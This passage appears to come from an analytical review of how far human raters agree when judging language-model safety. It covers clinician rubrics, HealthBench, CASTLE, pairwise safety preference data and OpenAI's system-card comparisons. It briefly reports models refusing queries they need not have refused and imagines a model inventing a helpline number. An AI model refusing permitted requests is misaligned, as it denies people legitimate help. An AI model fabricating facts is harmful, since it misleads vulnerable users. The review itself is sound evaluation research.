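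Boundaries are the best example for this argument. C could state the rule behind the low scores and applied it consistently, which careless scoring wouldn't produce. A used a different rule and accepted a response if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. If they had repeated the exercise, they would probably have disagreed in the same way.

But the rubric made this disagreement much more likely. A 2 for boundaries meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. The scale had no level for a response that gave no disclaimer but didn't overstep. If a model suggested seeing a doctor without mentioning that it was an AI, C could justify a 2 because the disclaimer was missing, and A could justify a 4 because the model recommended professional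 care.

Two yes-or-no questions would have avoided this problem: whether the response says it comes from an AI, and whether it gives a diagnosis or treatment plan. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on most of the answers. They could still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but a developer can set a policy on that and apply it to every checkpoint.

Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. This adds little evidence, because C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. The figure would have been about 92% even if C's scores had been unrelated to A's.

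### Which way the harm scales run

The harm scores fit the argument less well, partly because Jafari and colleagues describe the scales inconsistently. In their methods section and rubric, 5 is the best score on every scale, and a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. But when they discuss the results, they take higher harm scores to mean more harm. They conclude from C's means of 4.73 and 4.78 that C saw the responses as both more harmful and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, and that this reflects one coherent approach.

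The psychiatrists almost certainly scored in the direction the rubric defines. The definitions were on the screen as they scored, and a 1 for severity meant that death or irreversible harm was likely. If they had reversed the scale, C's scores would mean that typical answers from four mainstream models came close to causing deaths. C therefore considered the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, and was strict mainly about disclaimers and empathy.

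The psychiatrist with the lowest overall mean was the most lenient on both safety scales, which matters for a safety review. B gave the strictest harm scores, although A came across in the interviews as the one who put safety first. The three approaches may explain the quality scores but don't clearly explain the disagreement about harm.

### What three raters can and can't show

Only one psychiatrist used each approach, so the study can't separate the effect of an approach from one person's habits. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and the researchers used them partly to explain the disagreements they had found. People can often give a sensible reason for a score they gave on a quick impression.

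The scores show signs of such impressions. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists barely distinguished between them. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although a response can be warm and still overstep. The correlation was 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. Jafari and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the criteria relate, but B may simply have formed one opinion of each response and repeated it across several scales.

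Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody scored the same response twice, so their study can't measure how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Research on breast biopsies suggests that the share could be large. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined slides they had earlier classified as atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

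A better test would have a larger group of psychiatrists describe their approach before scoring, then score some responses twice, a few weeks apart. If the disagreement is principled, psychiatrists with the same approach should agree more with each other than with the rest, and each psychiatrist's repeat scores should be close to the first ones. Jafari and colleagues recommend the first step and suggest keeping the scores separate by approach instead of averaging them.

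The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one answer. B explained that judging a response meant imagining who would read it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. Two careful psychiatrists with the same approach could therefore score a response differently because one pictured a teenager living alone and the other an adult already seeing a therapist. A developer could reduce such disagreement by describing the user.

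### Physicians in HealthBench

There is some evidence that missing information causes disagreement between physicians in *HealthBench*, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians judged model responses on individual criteria, marking each criterion "met" or "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one response judged on one criterion, and 94% of cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

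Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.38. That is higher than for any of the psychiatrists' scales, but far below Krippendorff's minimum. *HealthBench* itself reports lower physician agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure (macro F1) gives the rarer "not met" judgements as much weight as the common "met" ones.

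The causes of disagreement also differ from those in the psychiatrists' study. Steady differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in their judgements. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for rater severity would barely reduce disagreement here, although it would matter a great deal for boundaries in the psychiatrists' study. Whether physicians judged cases in their own specialty made no measurable difference either, but each physician's specialty had to be guessed from the cases they had judged.

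The criterion being applied explains another 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency. This overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses that both physicians recognized. Given the 22% disagreement rate, these differences account for about a fifth of the total variance, and disagreement about particular cases accounts for about three-fifths.

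A separate group of physicians had already labelled some prompts by whether the uncertainty came from missing or unclear information, or from medicine having no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical question without a settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no visible effect. This is some evidence against the idea that specialists disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. It doesn't rule out differences of principle like those between the psychiatrists, because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and still want different things from an answer. The three rates average 19.2%, which matches the rate for the part of *HealthBench* about expressing uncertainty, so the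 result may not apply to the rest. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for the criteria used in each group.

Adding context would probably not remove most of the disagreement, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. All the wording and length measures together explained about 1%, although physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement.

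A developer also can't easily predict which cases specialists will disagree on. The best prediction from features such as length and wording scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1. Having two specialists judge a random sample is a more dependable way to measure how often they disagree.

Disagreement was above average for criteria about emergency referrals, at 25.8%. As with the psychiatrists' scores on suicide, agreement was no higher on an urgent topic. Disagreement was highest for criteria about asking the user for more context, at 30.0%.

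### The ten experts in CASTLE

Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement, in *CASTLE*, a benchmark of whether models give students safe answers suited to their circumstances. Ten expert annotators each scored 4,000 responses, half in Chinese and half in English, on five-point scales for recognizing risk, empathy, and fit with the student's background. The ICC was 0.87 for the average of the three scales and between 0.82 and 0.86 for the individual scales.

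Jia and colleagues don't state whether 0.87 is the reliability of one rater or of the mean of ten, but it is almost certainly that of one rater. If it were for the mean, the reliability of a single rater would be only 0.40 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Agreement between individual raters was much higher than that for the same scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and an average correlation between two raters of 0.85. If 0.87 is for one rater, the mean of all ten would have a reliability of around 0.98.

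The figures need checking against the original scores, because the three statistics differ by the same amounts in every case, which would be unusual for real scores. Jia and colleagues report all three for each scale and for the average, in Chinese, in English and in both languages together. In all 12 cases, the ICC is exactly 0.05 higher than alpha and exactly 0.02 higher than the average correlation.

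The workload is also a reason for caution. Each annotator gave 12,000 scores and received 100 dollars. At one minute per response, the work would have taken about 67 hours. Annotators who were unsure could consult the person leading the annotation, which helps people apply a rubric consistently but makes their scores less independent.

Even if the figures are correct, the responses were easier to tell apart than those the psychiatrists scored. Some models received only the student's question, and others also received a detailed profile that included the student's age, personality and recent failures. Annotators scored each response's fit with the student's background from 1, if it ignored the profile, to 5, if it was fully tailored. An annotator who had the profile could often see the difference immediately.

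The quality of the responses varied widely too. The automated judge Jia and colleagues used for the full benchmark gave 14% of responses a 1 for recognizing risk, 46% a 2, 26% a 3, 10% a 4 and 5% a 5. The variance of those scores is about 1. If the responses the experts scored varied as much, an ICC of 0.87 would imply an error variance of about 0.15. With the same error variance but only a seventh of the variance among responses, the ICC would be about 0.5.

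### Why the figures differ so much

| | Jafari and colleagues | Borgohain and Mariathas | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters per response | 3 psychiatrists | Usually 2 physicians | 10 experts |
| Judgement | Eight five-point scales | Met or not met, one criterion at a time | Three five-point scales |
| Information about the user | One message | The conversation | The question and a detailed profile |
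| Spread of responses | Mean harm scores of 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 | 77% of judgements "met" | Scores across the whole scale |
| Agreement for one rater | ICC of 0.09 to 0.30 | About 0.38, corrected for chance | ICC of 0.82 to 0.87 |

The variety of the responses probably explains much of the range, since the psychiatrists mostly read answers they considered fairly safe, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the psychiatrists had scored as precisely as the *CASTLE* experts, the responses would have had to be nearly identical to produce an ICC as low as 0.09. The psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries also differed by up to 1.7 points.

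The criteria also required different kinds of judgement. *CASTLE*'s annotators mostly checked whether a response contained specific content, such as a reference to the student's situation or advice to seek help. The psychiatrists had to predict how likely a stranger was to act on harmful advice and how serious the consequences would be. Their agreement varied even among scales applied to the same responses, and it was highest for active listening, which a rater can judge largely from the text. Raters should agree more when a rubric covers visible features, but such a rubric may miss a response that includes every recommended phrase and still gives dangerous advice.

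Narrow criteria also leave open who decides what a good answer contains. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria.

Those physicians probably left out details that the criteria required, and presumably weren't giving dangerous advice two-thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues also give every criterion equal weight, and note that the total doesn't replace a full safety audit. A safety reviewer should therefore mark in advance the few criteria whose failure makes a response unsafe, and measure agreement on those separately.

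### What calibration sessions can fix

The study can't measure how calibration affected the psychiatrists' agreement, because all three attended the same 90-minute session and the published results don't compare their agreement before and after it. Agreement was poor, but it might have been even worse without the session. A second meeting after the first 30 responses would probably have revealed that C was giving almost everything a 2 for boundaries, and the team could then have clarified the rule.

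Calibration, like worked examples, should help most when some raters are consistently stricter than others. It would probably help less in *HealthBench*, where physicians were almost equally lenient on average but disagreed about particular cases. Even for boundaries, equalizing the psychiatrists' average scores would leave the ICC at about 0.2 to 0.3. A clearer definition might raise it further by giving C a reason to use more of the scale, since C's scores are nearly all 2s and barely distinguish better responses from worse ones.

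Jafari and colleagues are right that too much discussion can produce conformity. Conformity matters little if the specialists are only applying a company rule, but a developer may also want to know whether they think the rule is clinically sensible. The developer can design the rubric so that each specialist scores the response under the rule and separately records whether they would have judged it differently without the rule.

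A team could test a session by randomly assigning half of its specialists to attend, and having everyone score one set of responses beforehand and a new set afterwards. The second set needs to be new because people may remember what the group decided about the practice examples. Including a few responses with a known error would show whether the specialists had become better at finding harm or had only become more likely to agree with each other.

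## Agreement when people choose the safer response

In two of the best-known collections of pairwise safety data, two people judging the same pair of responses chose the same one as safer 61% and 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a more recent collection, two specialists agreed on 97% of pairs. The collections used different raters, but they also differed in the question asked and in how far apart the two responses were, both of which can greatly affect agreement.

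### The early collections

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and tried to provoke harmful responses. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic largely let them decide what "harmful" meant. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic vetted them mainly on how well they wrote and didn't check how well they agreed.

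Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which they called poor. That is a kappa of 0.26 if both sides picked each response equally often. The figure doesn't measure agreement on safety alone, because more than two-thirds of the comparisons in the pool they sampled from were about helpfulness. Anthropic also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since a model trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices did several points worse on it than on the full test set. On the other hand, Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

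Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University split annotation into two stages in *BeaverTails*. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels but only 60.9% of the harmlessness preferences and 62.4% of the helpfulness preferences.

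Corrected for chance, those figures give agreement of about 0.63 for the labels and 0.22 for the harmlessness preferences, if raters had to choose and picked each side equally often. The labels may look far more reliable partly because raters can agree on one whenever they can tell a dangerous exchange from an innocent one, which is often easy. To rank responses, they had to find a difference between two answers to the same prompt, both from the same small model.

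The harmlessness agreement of 60.9% is also surprisingly low given the rules. Raters saw the safety labels while ranking and had to put every safe response above every unsafe one, so they should have agreed on every pair that contained one of each. If they agreed at least half the time on the other pairs, the rule gave both raters the same answer on at most 22% of pairs. But more than a fifth of pairs probably contained one safe and one unsafe response, since 45% of the labels were "safe". The most likely explanation is that raters didn't always see the same labels, because different crowdworkers labelled each response and often disagreed.

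*Safe RLHF* (2023), a companion project, also asked crowdworkers about safety and helpfulness separately, and they agreed on 66.5% of pairs for safety and 69.0% for helpfulness. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset from the same university, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 166,800 preferences from at least 28 annotators who worked jointly with an AI system, and they report that working with the AI made the annotations more consistent. If the annotators saw the same AI suggestions, some of that consistency came from the AI, and it wouldn't show how often people agree when they judge alone.

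### Specialists and narrower questions

The 97% figure comes from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which used human labels to test automated judges. It applies only to the half of the paper's 2,303 pairs that concerned child sexual abuse. Two subject-matter experts judged each of these pairs. The other half covered sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and the label for each pair was the majority choice of three trained annotators.

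| Collection | What raters chose | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | The more harmful or the more helpful response | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | The more harmless response | Crowdworkers | 60.9% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | The safer response | Crowdworkers | 66.5% |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025 | The safer response, or the better one if equally safe | Two child-safety experts | 97% |

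Expertise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Child sexual abuse is one of the few topics on which nearly everyone agrees about what is acceptable. The responses also came from five different models, so many pairs may have contained one refusal and one answer that complied. The psychiatrists and physicians in the previous section were also specialists, but they agreed far less.

The experts also had to choose the higher-quality response when both were equally safe, and they could call a tie only if the two were very similar. This gives raters a second basis for agreement, but it also means that a win can reflect quality rather than safety. A checkpoint that writes better refusals would beat an equally safe one that writes clumsy refusals, and a reader of the win rate would think the winner was safer.

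Raters can also agree closely about pairs when the question is narrower. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which concerns safety decisions about images and text, two annotators checked 4,231 comparisons of candidate answers and agreed on 90.1%, with a kappa of 0.80. The researchers had constructed each comparison so that a particular relation should hold between the answers, and the annotators judged whether it did, not which answer was safer. A kappa that high at 90.1% raw agreement implies that they used "yes" and "no" almost equally often, so they can't simply have approved everything. A safety team could similarly ask which response gives more usable detail about finding the address, instead of which is safer.

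### Safer, or better overall?

The safer of two responses can also be the less useful one. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. Detailed steps would be both the most helpful answer and the most harmful. A rater who has to choose the better response overall must weigh helpfulness against harm, so two raters who fully agree on how helpful and how harmful each response is can still choose differently.

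*Safe RLHF* measured the effect by asking crowdworkers for a single overall preference between responses from the project's first round. They agreed on 61.7% of pairs, about 5 percentage points less than when asked about safety alone and 7 less than for helpfulness alone. Researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate safety and helpfulness judgements, but less than 80% of the overall ones.

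If the raters followed the same rule as in BeaverTails, which ranked safe responses above unsafe ones, that rule could explain part of the gain in agreement on safety. Agreement on helpfulness also rose without such a rule, so asking about the two separately probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain, because BeaverTails raters also answered separate questions and their agreement (60.9% and 62.4%) was about the same as the overall figure in *Safe RLHF*. Differences between the sets of responses may affect agreement as much as the wording of the question does.

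Overall preferences wouldn't measure safety even if raters agreed on them perfectly. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences between medical answers with the same clinicians' rubric scores. Across about 5,160 comparisons, the preferred answer had the better harmlessness score in 54%, the same score in 42% and a worse score in 4%. A clinician can reasonably prefer one of two equally harmless answers, but all of those preferences would count towards a win rate. In the 4%, about 200 comparisons, clinicians preferred the answer they themselves scored as more harmful, and nobody could identify these cases from the preferences alone.

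When raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, they have to ignore things they would normally care about. Under the instructions for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a collection that includes images, raters must disregard safety completely when scoring helpfulness and give a bare refusal a 0. They may find it hard to call a detailed answer to a dangerous request helpful. Asking the safety question on a different day, or giving it to different raters, would make one judgment less likely to influence the other.

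### Two refusals, two violations

Raters have little basis for choosing the safer response when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable. Suppose both checkpoints decline to find the ex's address. One refuses in a single sentence, and the other also suggests returning her things through a mutual friend. One rater might choose the short refusal because it contains nothing that could go wrong. Another might choose the longer one because its suggestion makes a frustrated user less likely to look elsewhere. Both raters have understood the responses, but they have to guess which is safer if the rubric defines safety only by what a response gives away.

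When both responses are violations, one can still be much worse than the other. An answer that names a people-search website and one that explains how to follow the woman home are both violations, and raters should agree on which is safer. But people may wrongly assume that the preferred response is safe. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of preference data, reports that 45% of the preferred responses in BeaverTails were harmful. If those responses won the harmlessness ranking, the losing responses must have been harmful too, because raters had to rank any safe response above any unsafe one.

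People also have trouble repeating their own choices when the difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% (17 of 29) of those where they had originally called one response slightly better. The study is small and doesn't concern safety, but if one person can't reproduce their own judgments of slight differences, two raters are unlikely to agree on them.

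The researchers responded by testing their models only on the pairs with a clear preference, much as Anthropic had dropped its weakest preferences. This is sensible when training or testing a model that predicts preferences, but risky when comparing checkpoints, because a large number of close pairs is evidence that the checkpoints are about equally safe.

### How agreement falls as checkpoints converge

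A developer who keeps improving a model will produce more and more of these close pairs. The raters can then seem to get worse when nothing about them has changed. Suppose that when exactly one response in a pair is a violation, each rater independently chooses the other response 97% of the time. When both or neither are violations, each rater picks at random. If the checkpoints' violations fall on unrelated prompts, the results are:

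| Older and newer checkpoint's violation rates | Pairs with exactly one violation | Two raters agree | Newer checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 42% | 69% | 64% |
| 10% and 5% | 14% | 56% | 52% |
| 5% and 4% | 9% | 54% | 50% |

Agreement drops from 69% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from coin tossing. The raters still recognize a lone violation exactly as well as before, so retraining them wouldn't help. The win rate also shrinks towards 50%, and it doesn't show that the second step halved the number of violations.

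Agreement depends on how often the two responses to a prompt differ, which isn't the same as how much the checkpoints differ overall. Two checkpoints that each produce violations on 40% of prompts, independently of each other, would have a win rate of 50% and rater agreement of 71%. Successive checkpoints of one model probably fail on many of the same prompts, so pairs with exactly one violation should be rarer in practice than in the table.

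The share of pairs with exactly one harmful response can fall quickly during training. Over three rounds, *Safe RLHF* reduced the share of harmful responses on its test prompts from 53% to 2.5%. If the responses in each pair were drawn independently, about half of the pairs from the first model would contain exactly one harmful response, but only about 5% of pairs from the last. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly reports that a model that predicted crowdworkers' choices became less accurate when both responses were good. This may partly be because the model had few good responses in its training data.

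Raw agreement on safe-or-unsafe labels doesn't have to fall in this way, and can even rise. When Ji and colleagues had people, GPT-4 and a moderation model label responses from four models, the labels conflicted more often for the two least safe models. Two of the three sets of labels came from AI models, so this is only weak evidence about human raters. Still, a developer who uses both methods may well see agreement on labels hold steady while agreement on choices falls.

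To check whether the raters have changed, the developer could include the same hundred or so control pairs, each with one known violation, in every round. If agreement on the controls stays near 94% while agreement on the new pairs falls, the raters are as good as they were and the checkpoints have become more alike. If raters start to remember the controls, the developer should replace them gradually.

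### What ties do to the figures

Letting raters call a tie spares them from guessing, but it creates a new kind of disagreement. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Who Pays More for Safety?* They compared ordinary models with versions whose refusals had been removed, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An automated judge, GPT-5-mini, judged which response was more helpful. To check its judgments, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs.

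| Language | Same verdict, ties included | Kappa, ties included | Same winner when neither called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 0.66 | 93% |
| Korean | 77% | 0.63 | 88% |
| Chinese | 77% | 0.65 | 90% |

This is agreement between a person and a machine about helpfulness, so it can't be used to estimate how often two people agree about safety. Yoon and colleagues also left out a few pairs that they considered inherently ambiguous. The measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are treated. The person and the judge chose opposite winners in only 20 of 292 verdicts, but one called a tie and the other chose a winner in 47, and both called a tie in another 47. So when at least one of them called a tie, the other agreed only half of the time.

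Yoon and colleagues say that in those 47 mismatches both sides agreed on which response was better and differed only on whether the gap was large enough. The data don't show that agreement, because a person who answers "tie" hasn't said which response is better.

The closest human equivalent is Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment with students. Leaving out every pair that either student called a tie could have raised their agreement on direct choices from 59% to at most 76%, still well below 90%. The students made opposite choices on 19% of pairs, compared with 7% for Yoon and colleagues' annotators and the automated judge.

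Some people call ties much more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual raters called ties on between 0% and 25.7% of pairs, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Two raters at those extremes who judged the same pairs would disagree on at least 25.7% of them, even if they saw every difference in the same way. This habit resembles rater severity, but having one rater judge both responses doesn't cancel it. An instruction such as "call a tie only if you would be equally willing to release either response" would probably reduce the differences between raters.

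If raters can call ties, raw agreement may also stop falling as checkpoints converge. Suppose the raters in the earlier example call a tie on 95% of the pairs in which both or neither response is a violation, and never on the others. Their raw agreement would be 92% for the first pair of checkpoints and 91% for the last. Kappa would fall from about 0.87 to 0.61, because most verdicts in the last comparison would be ties and raters would often match by chance. The same raters would therefore appear more or less reliable depending on whether the review used a forced choice, a tie option scored by raw agreement or a tie option scored by kappa.

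A single agreement figure is a poor summary of pairwise data. It is more informative to report how often two raters chose the same response, how often both called a tie, how often only one did, and how often they chose opposite responses. Opposite choices are the most serious for a safety review because, whichever response wins, one rater considers it the more dangerous of the two.

### Order, length and tone

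Raters may also respond to features that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Anthropic hadn't expected them to check facts. In a safety review, a response to a suicidal user might look safer because it lists a helpline, even if the model made up the number.

There is less evidence about the effect of response order. In the aesthetics study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each rater chose item A in between 53% and 70% of comparisons. If the items were assigned to A and B at random, this suggests that raters favoured whichever came first. Otherwise, the A items may have been better.

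A habit of choosing the first response would affect agreement as well as win rates. Suppose two raters see no difference between two refusals, and each picks the first response 70% of the time. They will agree on 58% of such pairs if both see the same order, and on 42% if one sees the reverse. Randomizing the order once for each pair, and showing every rater that order, keeps the habit from biasing the win rate but inflates agreement. Randomizing it separately for each rater avoids the inflation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant hid the models' names and randomized the order for their annotators, but they tested the influence of order, length and tone only on automated judges. Some of these judges nearly always chose a response after the researchers had added an apology to it.

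There is even less evidence about how length and tone affect human safety choices, but a developer can measure all these effects on its own raters fairly cheaply. To test length, an editor could pad one response in each of 200 pairs without adding information. Half of the raters would see the padded version and half would see the original. If the padded response won 55% of the time and the original 48%, length alone would have raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, more than the gap between many successive checkpoints. The same design can test tone, by adding an apology before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer, and order, by swapping the two responses.

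## How developers have used human review to compare model versions

Developers usually release a language model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. Automated graders now produce the main safety scores in OpenAI's cards, but in 2025 OpenAI also published several reviews that used human judgments to compare a new model with an older one. Clinicians judged responses one at a time, and red teamers chose the safest of two or three. The newer model usually did better. OpenAI reported agreement between raters for only one of these reviews, and that figure could mean moderate agreement or very little beyond chance.

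### The clinicians' review of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They judged each response desirable or undesirable, which is rubric scoring with a pass-or-fail label. An updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (n = 677). It gave 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm (n = 630) and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the model (n = 507).

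The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but doesn't report how often they used each label, and the chance-corrected figure depends heavily on that:

| Share of labels that are "desirable" | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

"Fair" could mean 0.40 to 0.59 on Cicchetti's scale, which fits the first row. It could also mean 0.21 to 0.40 on Landis and Koch's scale, which would fit if about 75% of the labels were "desirable". All of these values are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

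Random errors tend to make the difference between two models look smaller than it is, so low agreement doesn't by itself cast doubt on the improvement. Suppose every response has a correct label and each clinician finds it 85% of the time, so that two clinicians agree on about 75% of responses. If GPT-4o's true rate of undesired responses were 40% and GPT-5's were 15%, the clinicians would report 43% and 25.5%. They would measure a fall of 41% when the real one was 62.5%.

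Rating errors could create a false improvement if they favoured one model, and OpenAI's description doesn't rule this out. OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians judged each response, whether the same clinicians judged both models, or whether they knew which model had written each response. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, but some wrote ideal responses or gave general advice, and OpenAI doesn't say how many rated responses. If OpenAI trained the new model on those ideal responses, any raters who had written some of them might have preferred answers in the same style.

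The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common undesired responses were. A 39% fall could be from 40% to 24% or from 10% to 6%, and the second would be much weaker evidence. The three values of n add up to 1,814, so they seem to count responses from all the models together. If half of the 677 responses came from each model and the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a drop from 40% to 24% would run from a 23% fall to a 51% fall. For a drop from 10% to 6%, it would run from a 64% fall to a 3% rise. The higher rates seem closer to the truth, since OpenAI chose hard conversations. Even at those rates, the gap between 39% and 52% is too small to show that GPT-5 improved more on suicide than on psychosis.

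### The automated scores have a different baseline

OpenAI published two other sets of results beside the clinicians' figures, and it's easy to mix them up. Both compare the updated GPT-5 with the GPT-5 of August 2025, while the clinicians' figures compare it with GPT-4o. Converted to the same form, the falls in responses that didn't meet OpenAI's standard are:

| Topic | Clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Estimate for real traffic, against August GPT-5 |
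|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% | About 80% |

The 170 experts found a reduction of 39% to 52%, but the post's opening sentence mentions them alongside a reduction of 65% to 80%, so a reader could easily assume that they measured the larger reduction.

The improvement on suicide was the largest of any topic in the clinicians' ratings but the smallest in the automated tests. These results could both be right if the August GPT-5 was already much better than GPT-4o on suicide and no better on the other topics. Alternatively, the automated grader and the clinicians may have used different standards. A developer could test for this by having clinicians label a random sample of the responses the grader scored, but OpenAI reports no such check with these results.

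### Red teamers choose between o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o

OpenAI had used pairwise comparison for earlier releases, including o1, its first full-size reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) describes a similar review in the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Red teamers wrote prompts about topics such as hacking, bioterrorism and fraud. They saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini side by side, without the models' names, and rated how safe each seemed. They could also call the remaining answers equally safe or say they didn't know.

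Other red teamers and a data-labelling company then rated the same conversations.

| Winner and loser | Rated by the prompt's writer | Rated by other red teamers | Rated by the labelling company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini over GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o1 over GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini over o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

All three groups ranked GPT-4o last and placed o1 and o3-mini about equal. But the people who wrote the prompts gave the newer models win rates 9 to 11 points lower than the other groups did. They may have been better judges, since they knew what they were trying to obtain and whether an answer would have helped, or they may have been less consistent. If they had picked at random in 30% of comparisons and otherwise agreed with their peers, they would also have given the newer models a win rate of about 73%.

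The close match between the other two groups doesn't show that they agreed on individual conversations. Two groups that each choose o3-mini 82% of the time would agree on about 70% of comparisons even if their choices were unrelated. The win rates come from a Bradley–Terry model, so the writers' first two rates predict the third exactly whether or not their choices were transitive.

OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. This removes pairs in which raters would mostly be guessing, but it can make a tiny difference between models look large. If an old model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and a new one to 1%, independently, the new model wins about 67% of the remaining conversations. If all conversations were included and ties counted as half a win, its win rate would be 50.5%. The filtered figure is useful for ranking the two models, but it doesn't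 show how often either is unsafe.

The win rates may also partly reflect how often each model refused, since a rater who is asked only about safety has no reason to penalize an unnecessary refusal. GPT-4o refused 34% of the queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%, and OpenAI notes that a model shouldn't necessarily have refused all of these queries.

### GPT-5 against o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more pairwise reviews, both comparing the reasoning version of GPT-5 with the older o3. In the first, 25 red teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw anonymized answers from both models and judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributes this to the level of detail in the answers and to a new kind of training that teaches the model to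 give a safe, general answer where older models would have refused outright.

An interval this narrow would take about 4,450 independent comparisons, or nearly 180 from each of the 25 red teamers. OpenAI adjusted the ratings by conversation and by user, which probably kept the busiest red teamers from dominating the result. But 25 experts are still a small sample. If their individual win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty from the choice of red teamers alone would be about 4 points either way, almost three times the published margin of error.

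OpenAI also calls GPT-5's advantage over o3 large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so 0.61 is closer to medium. OpenAI got this figure by comparing GPT-5's win rate of 65.1% with o3's 34.9%, which counts the same advantage twice because every win for one model is a loss for the other. If GPT-5's win rate is instead compared with the 50% expected from two equally safe models, h is only 0.31.

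The 65% for GPT-5 and the earlier 83% are also not evidence that progress slowed, because the GPT-5 red teamers rated their own conversations, while the 83% came from people who hadn't written the prompts. A closer comparison is the 72% to 73% that prompt writers gave o1 and o3-mini, but those models were compared with GPT-4o, while GPT-5 was compared with o3.

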